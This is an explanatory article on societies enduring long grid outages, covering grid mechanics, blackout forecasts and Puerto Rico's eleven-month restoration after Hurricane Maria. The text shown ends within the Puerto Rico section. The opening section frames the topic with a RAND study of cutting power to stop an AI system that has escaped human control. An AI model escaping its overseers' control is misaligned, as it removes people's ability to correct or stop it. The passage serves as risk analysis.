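# How societies endure weeks without the power grid: Puerto Rico, Venezuela and wartime Ukraine

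## How a power grid works, fails and is restarted

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that delivers electricity. Grids fail often, usually in one district for a few hours. Much more rarely, a whole society loses most of its grid electricity for days, weeks or months, as Puerto Rico did after Hurricane Maria in 2017, Venezuela in 2019, and Ukraine repeatedly since Russia began striking its power system in 2022. How long can a society live like that, and could it bear to do so by choice?

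The second half of the question comes from plans for stopping an AI system that has escaped human control, since the computers it runs on need electricity. In a 2025 paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer examined using an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown to do this. An ordered power cut is a similarly blunt measure.

### From plant to home

Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer at the plant raises this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts, because high-voltage lines lose less energy as heat, and transmission lines carry the power over long distances. Substations have transformers that lower the voltage in steps and switches that connect or isolate lines. Distribution lines, the local wires, bring the power to homes at 120 or 240 volts. These are North American figures from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's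 *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation of a 2003 failure in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Other countries use different voltages but much the same arrangement.

Power divides among all the available paths in this network, and operators cannot steer it as a valve steers water. When one line drops out, its load immediately shifts to the others.

Supply also has to match demand at every moment. Batteries and reservoirs store some energy, but plants must produce most electricity at the instant customers use it. Frequency, the number of times per second that the current alternates, shows whether the two are in balance. It is normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the extra load slows the spinning generators and the frequency falls. Large swings make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades, so automatic switches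 called protective relays disconnect plants if the frequency strays too far for too long. Each plant that disconnects leaves a bigger shortfall for the rest.

### Cascades and load shedding

Texas came close to losing its whole grid this way on 15 February 2021, when a winter storm froze power plants and fuel supplies while households needed more heat. S&P Global (2021) reported that the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and that more plants would have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine minutes. The better-known figure, that Texas was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse, is the time that remained before the nine-minute limit.

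The remedy was load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to bring demand down to the available supply. According to Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021), the grid operator, ERCOT, had already shed 2,000 megawatts when the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. It ordered another 3,000, which helped for only seconds, then 3,500 more at 1:55 a.m. Two minutes later the frequency was back around 59.7, and a last 2,000 megawatts brought it to normal. In about forty minutes, ERCOT had cut 10,500 megawatts, roughly 15 percent of the state's record winter demand. In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021), told Congress that a grid-wide blackout would likely have left every customer without grid power for several days to several weeks.

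Load shedding still did a great deal of harm. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards. The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts. Operators normally use rolling outages, in which districts take turns losing power. In Texas they struggled to do this because they had to spare the circuits of hospitals and police stations and hold at least another 25 percent of demand in reserve for automatic emergency cuts. That left few circuits to rotate, and some people went four days without power.

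The cuts also worsened the shortage. Most of the natural gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers, so load shedding cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power plants. Nobody knows how much gas was lost this way.

Lines can fail in a cascade too. In 2003 several lines in Ohio short-circuited on trees that the utility had not kept trimmed. Other lines took up their load, and the heavy current and sagging voltage on them resembled a short circuit, so relays switched them off as well. After one major line tripped just before 4:06 p.m., the collapse spread across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario within about seven minutes, taking down more than 508 generating units and affecting an estimated 50 million people. Most of New England kept its power because it separated into an electrical island, a section running on its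 own, where supply and demand happened to balance. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Its modelling suggested, though, that automatic load shedding in northeast Ohio, had it been installed, might have cut demand enough to limit or prevent the overloads that followed.

Load shedding does not stop every kind of cascade. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute because high voltage made generators disconnect one after another. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that automatic load shedding activated in both countries but failed because the cascade was driven by overvoltage. Lightly loaded lines raise voltage, so disconnecting customers is a poor way to correct an overvoltage.

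### Restarting a dead grid

Recovering from a blackout, the complete loss of grid power over an area, is difficult because power plants need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans, fuel systems and controls normally draw it from the grid. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) puts the requirement at 7 to 8 percent of capacity for nuclear plants and for thermal plants such as coal, 1.5 to 2 percent for gas turbines and 0.5 to 1 percent for hydropower. A 1,000-megawatt coal plant therefore needs 70 to 80 megawatts to start, and a hydropower plant of the same size needs 5 to 10.

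For this reason a black start, the restart of a dead grid from plants that can start without outside power, often begins at a dam. Hydropower makes up about a tenth of US generating capacity but about 40 percent of the units the country keeps and tests for black starts.

Operators must first find out which switches are open and what has broken. Then a small diesel generator at the dam powers the plant's own equipment, and the staff bring a turbine up to speed and voltage. The plant energises one transmission line to a second plant, which uses the power to run its pumps and start its generators. Meanwhile, the operators connect customers in small blocks, because output and demand have to grow together.

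This is the delicate part. After a long outage, customers can draw up to ten times their normal power for two to four seconds as all their motors start at once. They then draw up to twice the normal amount, settling back after about half an hour, because heaters, pumps and air conditioners that usually take turns are all running together. Too large a block can pull the frequency down, trip the generator and send everyone back to the beginning. (Venezuela's attempts to restart from its Guri dam in 2019 collapsed more than once.)

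Over a large area, crews do this in several places at once. Each energised island grows until it reaches another. Operators then match the frequency, voltage and timing of the two islands' alternating currents and close the switch between them. According to CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, the most common strategy among utilities is to build islands around black-start plants and then join them.

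Restart times vary considerably, even when the equipment is intact. Spain had eight such islands running within three hours of the 2025 collapse, despite some failed first attempts, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was back after about twelve hours and Spain's after fifteen and a half. In 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power. Magness's estimate for Texas is longer, at days to weeks, but Texas has only small links to its neighbours and many of its plants were frozen, whereas Spain could reconnect to a European grid that was still running.

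Full supply can also return long after the restart. Coal plants take many hours to raise steam, and nuclear plants usually need several days of tests and inspections. This is probably one reason parts of Ontario had rolling outages for more than a week after the 2003 blackout.

### Why large transformers are hard to replace

Operators can restart a grid in hours or days only if the equipment still works. Crews can put up new poles and wires fairly quickly if they have the materials. Large transformers are harder to replace quickly because manufacturers build them almost one at a time. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation, gives an average of about 1.3 units per design, so a spare from one substation may well not suit another. The largest weigh around 400 tons, and few US factories make them.

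Waiting times have grown as well. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect a plant to the grid. By May 2026, waits for high-capacity units had reached up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. Utilities can keep spares, but the GAO, which investigates federal spending for the US Congress, found that some cannot afford to buy and move them. When replacements will not arrive in time, a utility can also take working equipment from less important sites, according to Gracia and colleagues. A grid that loses many transformers at once could have some power back within weeks but still be short of capacity years later.

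### What stops, and when

Some services stop at once. Lifts halt, filling stations cannot pump fuel out of their underground tanks, and most shops cannot take cards, since a payment needs a working terminal, a data connection and a bank's computers. Gas and oil boilers generally need electricity for ignition, fans and pumps, so many homes lose their heating even when they have fuel. District heating also stops, because it relies on pumps to move hot water from central plants to the many buildings it heats. Refrigerators begin to warm, which matters most to people who depend on chilled medicines. Anyone on a ventilator at home needs another source of power almost immediately.

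Other services have reserves. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) gives typical US figures, mostly without sources, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Most telephone and internet sites have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours. Mobile masts and data centres often also have generators with fuel for 24 to 48 hours, although calls may fail much earlier because too many people try to phone at once.

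Water lasts somewhat longer. Texas requires large cities to store at least 200 gallons (about 750 litres) for every connection, half of it in raised or pressurised tanks that can feed the pipes without pumps. That is roughly two days of normal use, and generators at the waterworks might make it last three or four. Sewage pumps and treatment plants need more fuel and maintenance after a day or two. Without them, raw sewage flows into rivers or, worse, backs up into streets and buildings.

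Hospitals have generators and high priority for scarce diesel. In Crump's scenario, hospitals and radio stations are among the few places that still have power after a week. But to keep their generators running, hospitals need fuel deliveries, which depend on fuel depots, passable roads and drivers who can be reached by phone.

These reserves run down together, and restarting the grid depends on some of them. Operators use telephone and data links to monitor substations and switch them remotely. If those links fail, staff have to drive to the substations, read the gauges and work the switches by hand on instructions from a control centre. Gas turbines need pressure in the pipeline, and the compressors that maintain it often run on electricity. So a black start on the fifth day is likely to be harder than one on the first, even if nothing else in the grid has broken.

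### Degrees of outage

News reports use "blackout" for situations that people experience very differently. Sometimes nobody has grid power, and every reserve is draining at the same time. Sometimes each district has power for some hours a day, which is still a hardship, but people can plan around the schedule to charge batteries, fill water tanks, cool a refrigerator and open a shop. Sometimes only priority users have power, so homes are dark but the taps still run and the hospital has light.

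Keeping power for priority users takes preparation. Gracia and colleagues separate critical loads, which the grid needs for its own recovery (control centres, gas compressors, substations), from priority loads such as hospitals, waterworks, telephone exchanges and oil refineries. Sites left off a list can lose power, as the gas sites in Texas did. Utilities mostly switch whole circuits, so a house on a hospital's circuit keeps its power, while a clinic on an ordinary circuit may lose it. A government that deliberately disconnected a wide area, leaving the equipment intact, would have to decide which of these conditions to impose.

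The size of an outage also depends on what one counts. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes, each using one kilowatt, and one factory using 1,000 kilowatts. Everyone loses power, and the homes get it back after 2 hours and the factory after 20.

| | Customers cut off | Customer-hours lost | Unserved energy (kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Factory | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
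| Total | 1,001 | 2,020 | 22,000 |

Households are almost all of the customers affected, so by customer count this outage is nearly over after two hours. But the factory accounts for 91 percent of the unserved energy, the electricity that customers would have used, and most of the total is still to come. Real outages also compare differently depending on the measure. The 2003 blackout affected about eleven times as many people as the Texas one but lost only about three times as many megawatts at its worst point. If the factory were the town's water pumping station, it would still be one customer in 1,001, and none of these figures would include the thousand homes without water.

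## What experts expected before 2017

Before 2017, researchers had few long outages to study, so most forecasts of life without power were scenarios. Researchers assumed a blackout of a certain size and length, then worked out which services would fail and when. The predicted outcomes ranged from a few weeks of heavy losses to the death of most of the population. Much of the difference came from assumptions about repairs.

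### Germany: breakdown within a week

The most detailed forecast came from TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010) examines how an outage of at least two weeks across several German states would affect telecommunications, transport, water, food, health care, finance and, as a special case, prisons. It summarizes a study that TAB published in full as a book in 2011. The researchers worked from expert interviews and had no budget for computer modelling, according to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, Jehn's later review of the book.

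In this scenario, trains and underground lines stop at once with passengers aboard, and most landline phones go dead. Callers overload the mobile networks within minutes. Tap water fails within hours in districts that depend on pumps, because most German waterworks had storage and emergency power for only short interruptions. Farm generators usually run out of fuel after about a day. Pigs and chickens in barns that hold thousands of animals then often die within hours, because workers cannot feed and water so many animals or ventilate the barns by hand.

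By the second day of a blackout, most people would have stopped driving for lack of fuel. Petermann told a parliamentary hearing, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011), that doctors' surgeries, nursing homes and dialysis centres would stop providing basic services after 24 to 48 hours. Hospitals would hold out longer because the law required them to have generators, but they would also receive the patients other facilities had turned away. Few food warehouses could power their freezers for more than two days, and shops would sell out within a few days. Petermann and colleagues expected shortages of insulin, blood and dialysis fluid by the end of the first week, along with a general breakdown of medical care and many deaths.

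Some services keep working. Banks still settle payments with one another and stock exchanges stay open, though customers can no longer get cash. Large airports handle some flights. Germany also had 5,200 emergency wells, which by Jehn's account could supply about 15 litres per person per day, and large oil reserves, mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill lorries by gravity.

The country in this scenario still has fuel, food and some water, but struggles to move them. Officials have to divide diesel among hospitals, waterworks, fire engines and food warehouses, mostly without working phones. Petermann told the hearing that fuel and emergency power were the weak point in every sector. Shortly before a 2004 exercise that simulated an outage of about two weeks in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, one German authority noticed that nobody had connected its new situation centre to the emergency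 supply.

The forecast is most convincing for the first few days, because it rests on known stocks of batteries, fuel and food. After that it becomes guesswork, and Jehn reports that Petermann and colleagues thought predictions beyond a week mostly impossible. They also assumed that the whole area would stay without grid power throughout. If operators could reconnect just the waterworks and main hospitals in the first week, diesel demand would fall and the later stages might look quite different. Petermann considered such a long outage fairly unlikely, because it would take lasting damage to central equipment such as large transformers.

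### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

A far bleaker forecast came from the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to assess the threat of an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes more than about 25 miles (40 kilometres) above the ground sends out such a pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics everywhere within line of sight. According to the commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), one such attack might shut down a large part of the grid almost instantly, and US factories no longer made some critical components, which ordinarily took up to a year to obtain.

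The claim that up to 90 percent of Americans could die within a year dates to a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008. The transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), shows that the number came from a novel. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which a pulse destroys the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90 percent of the population is dead and 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and the commission's chairman, William Graham, answered, "We think that is in the correct range."

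Graham explained that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but Americans had once lived without it. He thought a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, or ten percent of the population.

This is a rough comparison with the nineteenth century. The United States had about 31 million inhabitants in 1860 and about 50 million in 1880. Using the later year would raise the share of survivors from one in ten to one in six. The country could have supported more people in either year, since its population was growing fast and it exported food. But Americans in 1860 had the draught animals, tools and skills for that life, and most Americans today do not. The argument also depends on the power staying off everywhere for a year, with little help from abroad.

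Another commissioner, Lowell Wood, said the commission estimated that an outage of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people, and perhaps many more. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes him as saying that most Americans would die in that time and that the country would be reduced to what it had in the 1880s. But both Wood's and Graham's forecasts assume an outage of about a year, and engineers disagree about whether a pulse would cause one.

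At the hearing, Bartlett described a world in which the pulse had destroyed the large transformers and replacements took about a year and a half to arrive. Graham said the commission's test data supported this, though the commission had lacked the money and staff for comprehensive tests. The main challenge came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities support. EPRI (2017) found that a single high-altitude burst would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of heat damage.

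EPRI published a broader three-year study in April 2019. It found that an electromagnetic pulse could damage control electronics, partly through voltage surges in the cables connected to them, and could cause a regional voltage collapse. Possible damage to large transformers was minimal, according to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019). Power Magazine reported that the research did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. Utility Dive reported that Randy Horton of EPRI told an audience, in response to the nine-in-ten claim, "Our research and what we did didn't show that."

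EPRI had examined only the transmission system, as Horton acknowledged in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. A pulse would also hit power plants and everything else with electronics, and a grid with undamaged transformers still cannot restart if the plants' controls have burnt out. Critics in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, which had brought together nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists that spring, thought the study dangerously reassuring. The task force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the country would not build effective protection if policymakers relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions.

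EPRI's findings make a year-long national blackout seem less likely, at least from damage to transmission equipment, but they don't help estimate how many people would die in one. Graham's comparison with a rural economy is weak evidence for the death toll, and the precise figure of 90 percent deserves little weight.

### A blackout for insurers

*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a cyber attack that leaves 93 million people without power in 15 US states and Washington, DC. The attackers plant malware in the control rooms of power plants in the Northeast, where it goes unnoticed until a chosen day. In the basic version, it then damages 50 generators, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Top $1 Trillion in Damage*. *Business Blackout* puts the scenario's probability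 within the once-in-200-years range for which insurers should prepare.

Some areas get power back within a day, while others wait for weeks. Risk & Insurance's *2016 Most Dangerous Emerging Risks* puts the time to restore 90 percent of the power at two, three or four weeks, depending on the variant. In the German scenario, by contrast, nobody has grid power for at least two weeks.

Lloyd's estimated the total cost to the US economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme variant, or roughly $2,600 to $11,000 for each person cut off. The totals cover five years and include damaged equipment, lost sales, disrupted supply chains and long-term effects. Risk & Insurance reported a lower range for the same scenario, $61 billion to $223 billion, probably because it counted fewer kinds of loss. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals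 potentially catastrophic impact* (2015), insurers would pay $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion in claims, so most of the loss would be uninsured.

Lloyd's also expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, water supplies to be disrupted as pumps stopped, and ports to close. But the scenario is mainly a way of estimating financial losses and is less useful as a forecast of how people would live.

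### The long outages already on record

Petermann and colleagues wrote that earlier outages had lasted no more than a few days. That overlooks at least two, both in 1998.

In January of that year an ice storm brought down around a thousand steel pylons and tens of thousands of wooden poles in Quebec. At the worst point more than three million people, nearly half the province, had no power. Many got it back within days, but some in the hardest-hit area, south-east of Montreal, waited about a month. People moved in with relatives who had electricity or a wood stove, or slept in shelters in schools and community halls. Canada sent out about 16,000 troops, who cleared branches, helped the line crews and went door to door looking for people in trouble. Boucherville, a suburb of Montreal, used a diesel locomotive to power public buildings.

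Montreal's water treatment plants also lost power, and the city came within hours of running out of water before the utility, Hydro-Québec, restored power to the plants. About 30 people died in Canada because of the storm, from causes such as hypothermia, house fires and carbon monoxide from improvised heating.

Central Auckland, in New Zealand, lost power on 20 February 1998 after the four main cables feeding the business district failed one by one over about a month. The crisis lasted about five weeks, until engineers put up a temporary overhead line. Businesses hired generators or sent their staff to work from home, suburban offices or other cities. Most of the several thousand people who lived in the district had to find somewhere else to stay.

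The Auckland outage was very long, but it covered such a small area that people could escape it by travelling a few kilometres. Quebec is the better comparison with the German scenario. Its worst-hit towns went without power for about twice the scenario's two-week minimum, and deaths across the country stayed in the tens. But those towns could draw on soldiers, generators and supplies from places that still had electricity, and crews reconnected the most important sites first. A blackout across several large states would leave fewer neighbours able to help.

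The German authors could draw on a smaller blackout in their own country. In November 2005, heavy snow cut off power to about 250,000 people in the Münsterland, in north-western Germany, some for up to a week. In a survey reported by TAB (2010), 67 percent of households had to throw away spoiled food and 14 percent had no way to shop. Riehm (2015) noted in *Blackout* that most residents in the same survey could use neither a landline nor a mobile phone, and that battery radios became one of the main sources of news.

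### Predictions that later outages could test

Predictions about public order were mixed. Petermann and colleagues expected some people to become reckless and violent, quarrels to break out when customers could not pay, and the state to fail in its duty to protect life, but they also expected cooperation and kindness. A TAB briefing on the same project was more optimistic. It called mass panic a myth, described large-scale looting during outages as untypical, and judged that calm, helpful behaviour was much more common in disasters. TAB also conceded that nobody had sound evidence about behaviour in outages lasting weeks.

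Most Germans told a Red Cross survey that they could look after themselves through a two-week outage, but TAB estimated that households normally had enough food for three to five days. At the 2008 hearing, Graham agreed that an average US city had about three days' supply of food.

| Subject | Prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Norms weaken and some people turn violent, but helping is more common than panic, and mass looting is untypical | TAB |
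| Water | Pumped supplies fail within hours, then hygiene worsens and the risk of disease grows | Petermann and colleagues |
| Food | Shops empty within a few days, and distribution fails before the country's reserves run out | Petermann and colleagues |
| Deaths | A large number by the end of the first week | Petermann and colleagues |
| Deaths | Up to nine in ten people after a year without infrastructure | Graham, at the House Armed Services Committee hearing |
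| Repair time | 90 percent of power back in two to four weeks, even with dozens of damaged generators | Lloyd's, as reported by Risk & Insurance |
| Repair time | Up to a year to obtain some critical components, even in normal times | EMP Commission |

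## Puerto Rico, 2017–2018: eleven months of repair

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and cut power to every customer on the grid. Puerto Rico took 24 weeks to reconnect 90 percent of its customers and almost as long again to reach the rest. In the Lloyd's scenario, 90 percent of the power is back within two to four weeks. The blackout was the longest in US history, and much of the delay came from the utility's insolvency and a shortage of ordinary poles and wire.

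### A utility in bankruptcy

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public corporation, ran the whole grid and served about 1.5 million customers. It owed about $9 billion. According to *Repair or Rebuild*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, it owed more than any other operating public corporation in the country. In 2014 PREPA ran short of money to buy fuel. In July 2017, two months before the storms, a federal oversight board put it into a process much like bankruptcy.

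PREPA was also losing customers. Puerto Rico's population fell from 3.8 million in 2004 to 3.3 million in 2017, and demand for electricity fell by 18 percent in ten years, according to GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019). PREPA put off maintenance and cancelled its tree-trimming programme near power lines. Officials from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told GAO that this contributed to the destruction of the lines. When the storms came, the power plants were about 40 years old on average and PREPA had lost 1,000 operational employees in five years, E&E News (2018) reported.

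### What the storms broke

Hurricane Irma passed close to the island on 6 September and left about two thirds of customers without power. PREPA was still reconnecting hundreds of thousands of them when Maria arrived two weeks later, with winds of 155 miles (250 kilometres) per hour.

Maria flooded power plants along the coast, battered their cooling towers, and flooded or badly damaged two thirds of the substations. But the lines suffered most. E&E News reported that only about 20 percent of the transmission towers still worked, whereas a mainland hurricane as strong as Katrina might damage 20 percent. The Government of Puerto Rico's *Grid Modernization for Puerto Rico* says the storm destroyed 25 percent of the towers, which may well be compatible with the E&E figure, since damaged towers can stop working without being destroyed. Damage to the local wires was just as widespread. NYU Tandon's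 *A study on the association of socioeconomic and physical cofactors* reports that an average of 80 percent of the distribution system was out of order for months.

The damage to lines mattered so much because of where the power plants are. Most of the big ones are on the south coast, while about two million people live in and around San Juan in the north, across a forested mountain range. Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, noted that the Palo Seco plant near San Juan was out of service and that most of the remaining capacity, 3,565 megawatts, was in the south. Puerto Rico's peak demand was only around 3,000 megawatts, so the southern plants might have supplied nearly everyone, but their power could not reach the capital until crews repaired the lines over the mountains.

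Those lines were also hard to reach for repairs. PREPA had used helicopters to put many of the towers on hilltops, where they were most exposed to the wind. Debris and 41,000 landslides closed all but 400 of the island's 16,700 miles of road.

### From zero to "100 percent"

FEMA's *Puerto Rico One Year After Hurricanes Irma and María* (2018) puts the share of customers with power at 21 percent after 30 days, 49 percent after 60 and 65 percent after 90. But until January, PREPA could not estimate how many customers had power, and its first figure, for 3 January 2018, was 58 percent. FEMA's earlier figures probably measured the plants' output as a share of normal, which was the usual official measure that autumn. Reconnecting a factory raises that share far more than reconnecting a house does.

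The record is clearer from January. According to the daily estimates in GAO's report, PREPA had reconnected 75 percent of customers by 10 February, 90 percent by 7 March and 99 percent by 21 May, and it reconnected the last on 15 August. Reconnecting the first 90 percent took 168 days. The last 10 percent took another 161 days, including 86 for the final 1 percent, about 15,000 customers.

The repaired grid was also fragile. On 12 April contractors felled a tree onto a transmission line and 840,000 customers lost power. Six days later an excavator hit another line and blacked out the whole island, according to *Puerto Rico's recovery, 7 months after Hurricane Maria* (Holmes, 2018). One accident could do this because several major lines were still out of service, leaving no alternative route for power when a working line failed. PREPA restored power to everyone by midday the next day. Restarting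 the grid took about a day when most of the equipment worked, so nearly all of the eleven months went on repairs.

PREPA's daily figures do not show the blackout of 18 April, when the whole island had no power. They put the share of customers restored at 97.2 percent on both 17 and 18 April and 97.3 percent on 19 April. PREPA based the figures on the number of meters along each working line, so they tracked repairs rather than whether people had electricity that day.

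The final "100 percent" figure covers only customers whose buildings could safely take power, and FEMA reported that more than 166,000 homes needed repair or reconstruction. The figure also includes places that were running on temporary generators. Vieques and Culebra, two small islands that used to get their power through an undersea cable, still depended on generators in December 2018. Total electricity sales were back to their earlier level by April and May 2018, but GAO noted that sales to households still lagged, partly because of continuing outages.

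### Why repairs took so long

After a big storm, American utilities normally lend each other crews, and the one that asks for help repays the others. PREPA did not ask until 31 October, six weeks after Maria. Its chief executive, Ricardo Ramos, told E&E News that he had decided against asking because PREPA could not afford to repay them. T&D World's *Puerto Rico Grid* (2018) gives a further reason: Puerto Rico had no signed agreements it could use quickly, and outside companies could not take the risk of working without them.

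Ramos instead gave a $300 million contract to Whitefish Energy, a two-man company from Montana, to repair the transmission system. The contract became a political scandal, PREPA cancelled it, and Ramos resigned on 17 November. PREPA had turned to the mainland utilities only after the federal government promised to cover the full cost of repairing the grid.

Even then, their crews did not start to arrive until mid-January. PREPA had no command structure for emergencies, so Carlos Torres, a retired emergency manager from New York's electricity company, had to build one before he could use the crews. New York had responded faster, sending ten people to assess the damage within two days of the storm, at the governor's request. It had 88 lineworkers on the island by mid-November.

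The federal government was poorly prepared to repair the grid. On 30 September FEMA put the US Army Corps of Engineers in charge of the federal repairs. The Corps usually supplies generators after hurricanes, and it had never led large-scale grid repairs in a domestic disaster. It had no contract in place for the work, so it adapted another contract and awarded new ones in October and December. A formal challenge to one of these contracts delayed the arrival of more lineworkers. FEMA officials also told GAO that the Corps took longer to buy supplies than a utility normally would, because of its contract reviews.

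The table gives the number of lineworkers on the island, using PREPA's figures as published by GAO.

| Date | Lineworkers | Of whom Army Corps and its contractors | Customers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2017 | 1,835 | 491 | No estimate yet |
| 1 December | 2,874 | 1,096 | No estimate yet |
| 5 January 2018 | 3,531 | 1,680 | 59% |
| 2 February | 5,956 | 3,077 | 71% |
| 2 March | 3,903 | 1,273 | 89% |
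| 6 April | 2,059 | 468 | 96% |
| 4 May | 1,987 | 672 | 98% |
| 25 May | 1,340 | 0 | 99% |

Even at its February peak, the workforce was small by mainland standards. One utility, Entergy, brought in 16,000 lineworkers after Hurricane Katrina, and almost 60,000 people responded to Irma. Torres thought more workers would not have helped, because there was no room for them on a small island with steep hills and narrow roads. He compared adding more to putting ten mechanics on one car engine.

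That may be true of a mountain road in February, but it is less convincing for early November, when the whole island had only about 2,000 lineworkers. Restoration was fastest in February, when the workforce was largest, with a gain of about 17 percentage points in four weeks. More supplies were also reaching the island by then, so the extra workers may not explain all of the increase in speed. The slowdown after March probably had more to do with where the remaining customers lived. Crews were working on remote lines that served few people, so each repair reconnected fewer customers.

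Supplies were seriously short for months. A few days before Irma, Ramos had assured the public that PREPA had enough equipment for 45 days, but it did not have enough to repair even Irma's damage. Mainland utilities had already claimed most of the available poles, wire and transformers after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma and the California wildfires. PREPA also had to place special orders for some equipment that mainland utilities did not use. Factories shipped supplies as fast as they could make them, and some of the 40-foot poles were made from trees that were still standing in South Carolina in December. In February, mayors still saw crews standing idle because they had nothing to install. Meanwhile, the Corps found that PREPA was hoarding supplies in one of its warehouses.

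Everything also had to cross about 1,000 miles of ocean. On the mainland, a crew can drive to a damaged area and start work the next day. For Puerto Rico, crews first drove their trucks to a port such as Jacksonville, Florida. Loading up to 100 trucks onto a barge took a day, chaining and welding them to the deck took another, and the crossing took one to two weeks. About a thousand trucks made the trip. A storm at sea ruined a truck sent by a Baltimore utility.

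E&E News estimated that PREPA's debt alone delayed the recovery by at least six weeks. The effects of the other causes are harder to separate, because repairs require both crews and poles. A solvent utility with trimmed trees, spare parts and signed agreements would probably still have needed months to rebuild lines across the island's mountains, but fewer than eleven.

### What the federal money bought

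By July 2018 FEMA had committed about $3.2 billion to restoring electricity in Puerto Rico. About $2 billion of this was for work by federal agencies and their contractors, mainly under the Corps, and the rest was grants. GAO later put the total federal cost at about $3.9 billion, or roughly $2,600 per customer.

The money paid for thousands of lineworkers and for hardware. By April 2018 the Corps had delivered 51,000 poles, 5,400 miles (8,700 kilometres) of wire and 9,100 transformers. Nearly all of those transformers must have been the small kind that serves a few buildings, because the island has far fewer large ones than that. Puerto Rico needed so many ordinary parts at once that supplying them delayed the repairs. The slow replacement of large equipment, which had worried the EMP Commission, was not the main problem there.

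Much of the work was patching. The Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico* (2018) describes crews attaching lines to damaged poles and leaving some weak poles and towers standing. In one coastal town, a crew from Detroit found a pole that had snapped near its base and had hung over a main street for six months. They splinted it with a stout piece of wood. This was a sensible way to restore power quickly, but the grid still needed rebuilding.

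### The generator programme

While crews repaired the lines, the Corps installed emergency generators at hospitals, relief centres and other critical sites. It had installed more than 2,300 by the end of May 2018, an average of about nine a day over more than eight months. The previous record was 310, after Katrina. FEMA put the number of sites at 1,300.

After installing the emergency generators, the Corps had to keep them fuelled and serviced, along with hundreds of others that did not belong to the federal government. FEMA had to extend the programme twice, eventually to April 2019. More than 700 generators were still in use in mid-May 2018, when PREPA had reconnected almost 99 percent of customers. By December the Corps was supporting 24, seven of which supplied Vieques and Culebra.

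A few much larger generators fed the grid itself. FEMA installed two 30-megawatt mobile units at Palo Seco to steady the supply around San Juan, and a third at Yabucoa in the south-east. These could help thousands of customers at once, but only where the local power lines worked.

After the storm, FEMA set up four new warehouses on the island and stocked them with 630 generators, among other supplies. That would be a much better start than in 2017, though 630 is only about a quarter of the generators the Corps eventually installed.

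### Who got power back first

Utilities usually restore power to essential services such as hospitals first, then make whichever repairs reconnect the most customers. This quickly raises the number of customers with power, but people in thinly populated areas wait longest. Two studies examined who those people were.

Román and colleagues used satellite images of Puerto Rico at night to measure how bright each area was over the six months after Maria. The original images were too coarse to distinguish neighbourhoods, so the researchers sharpened them with daytime images of built-up land. They compared each area's brightness with its pre-storm level. If an area shone at half its usual brightness for 60 days, they counted that as 30 days without electricity. The results broadly matched PREPA's reports for the island, differing by about 18 percent on average.

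By this measure, rural municipalities lost 131 days of electricity on average and urban ones 115. The gap could be larger within a single municipality. The city of Ponce lost 96 days, while the rest of its municipality lost 148. NASA reported that rural communities accounted for 61 percent of the 3.9 billion customer-hours lost.

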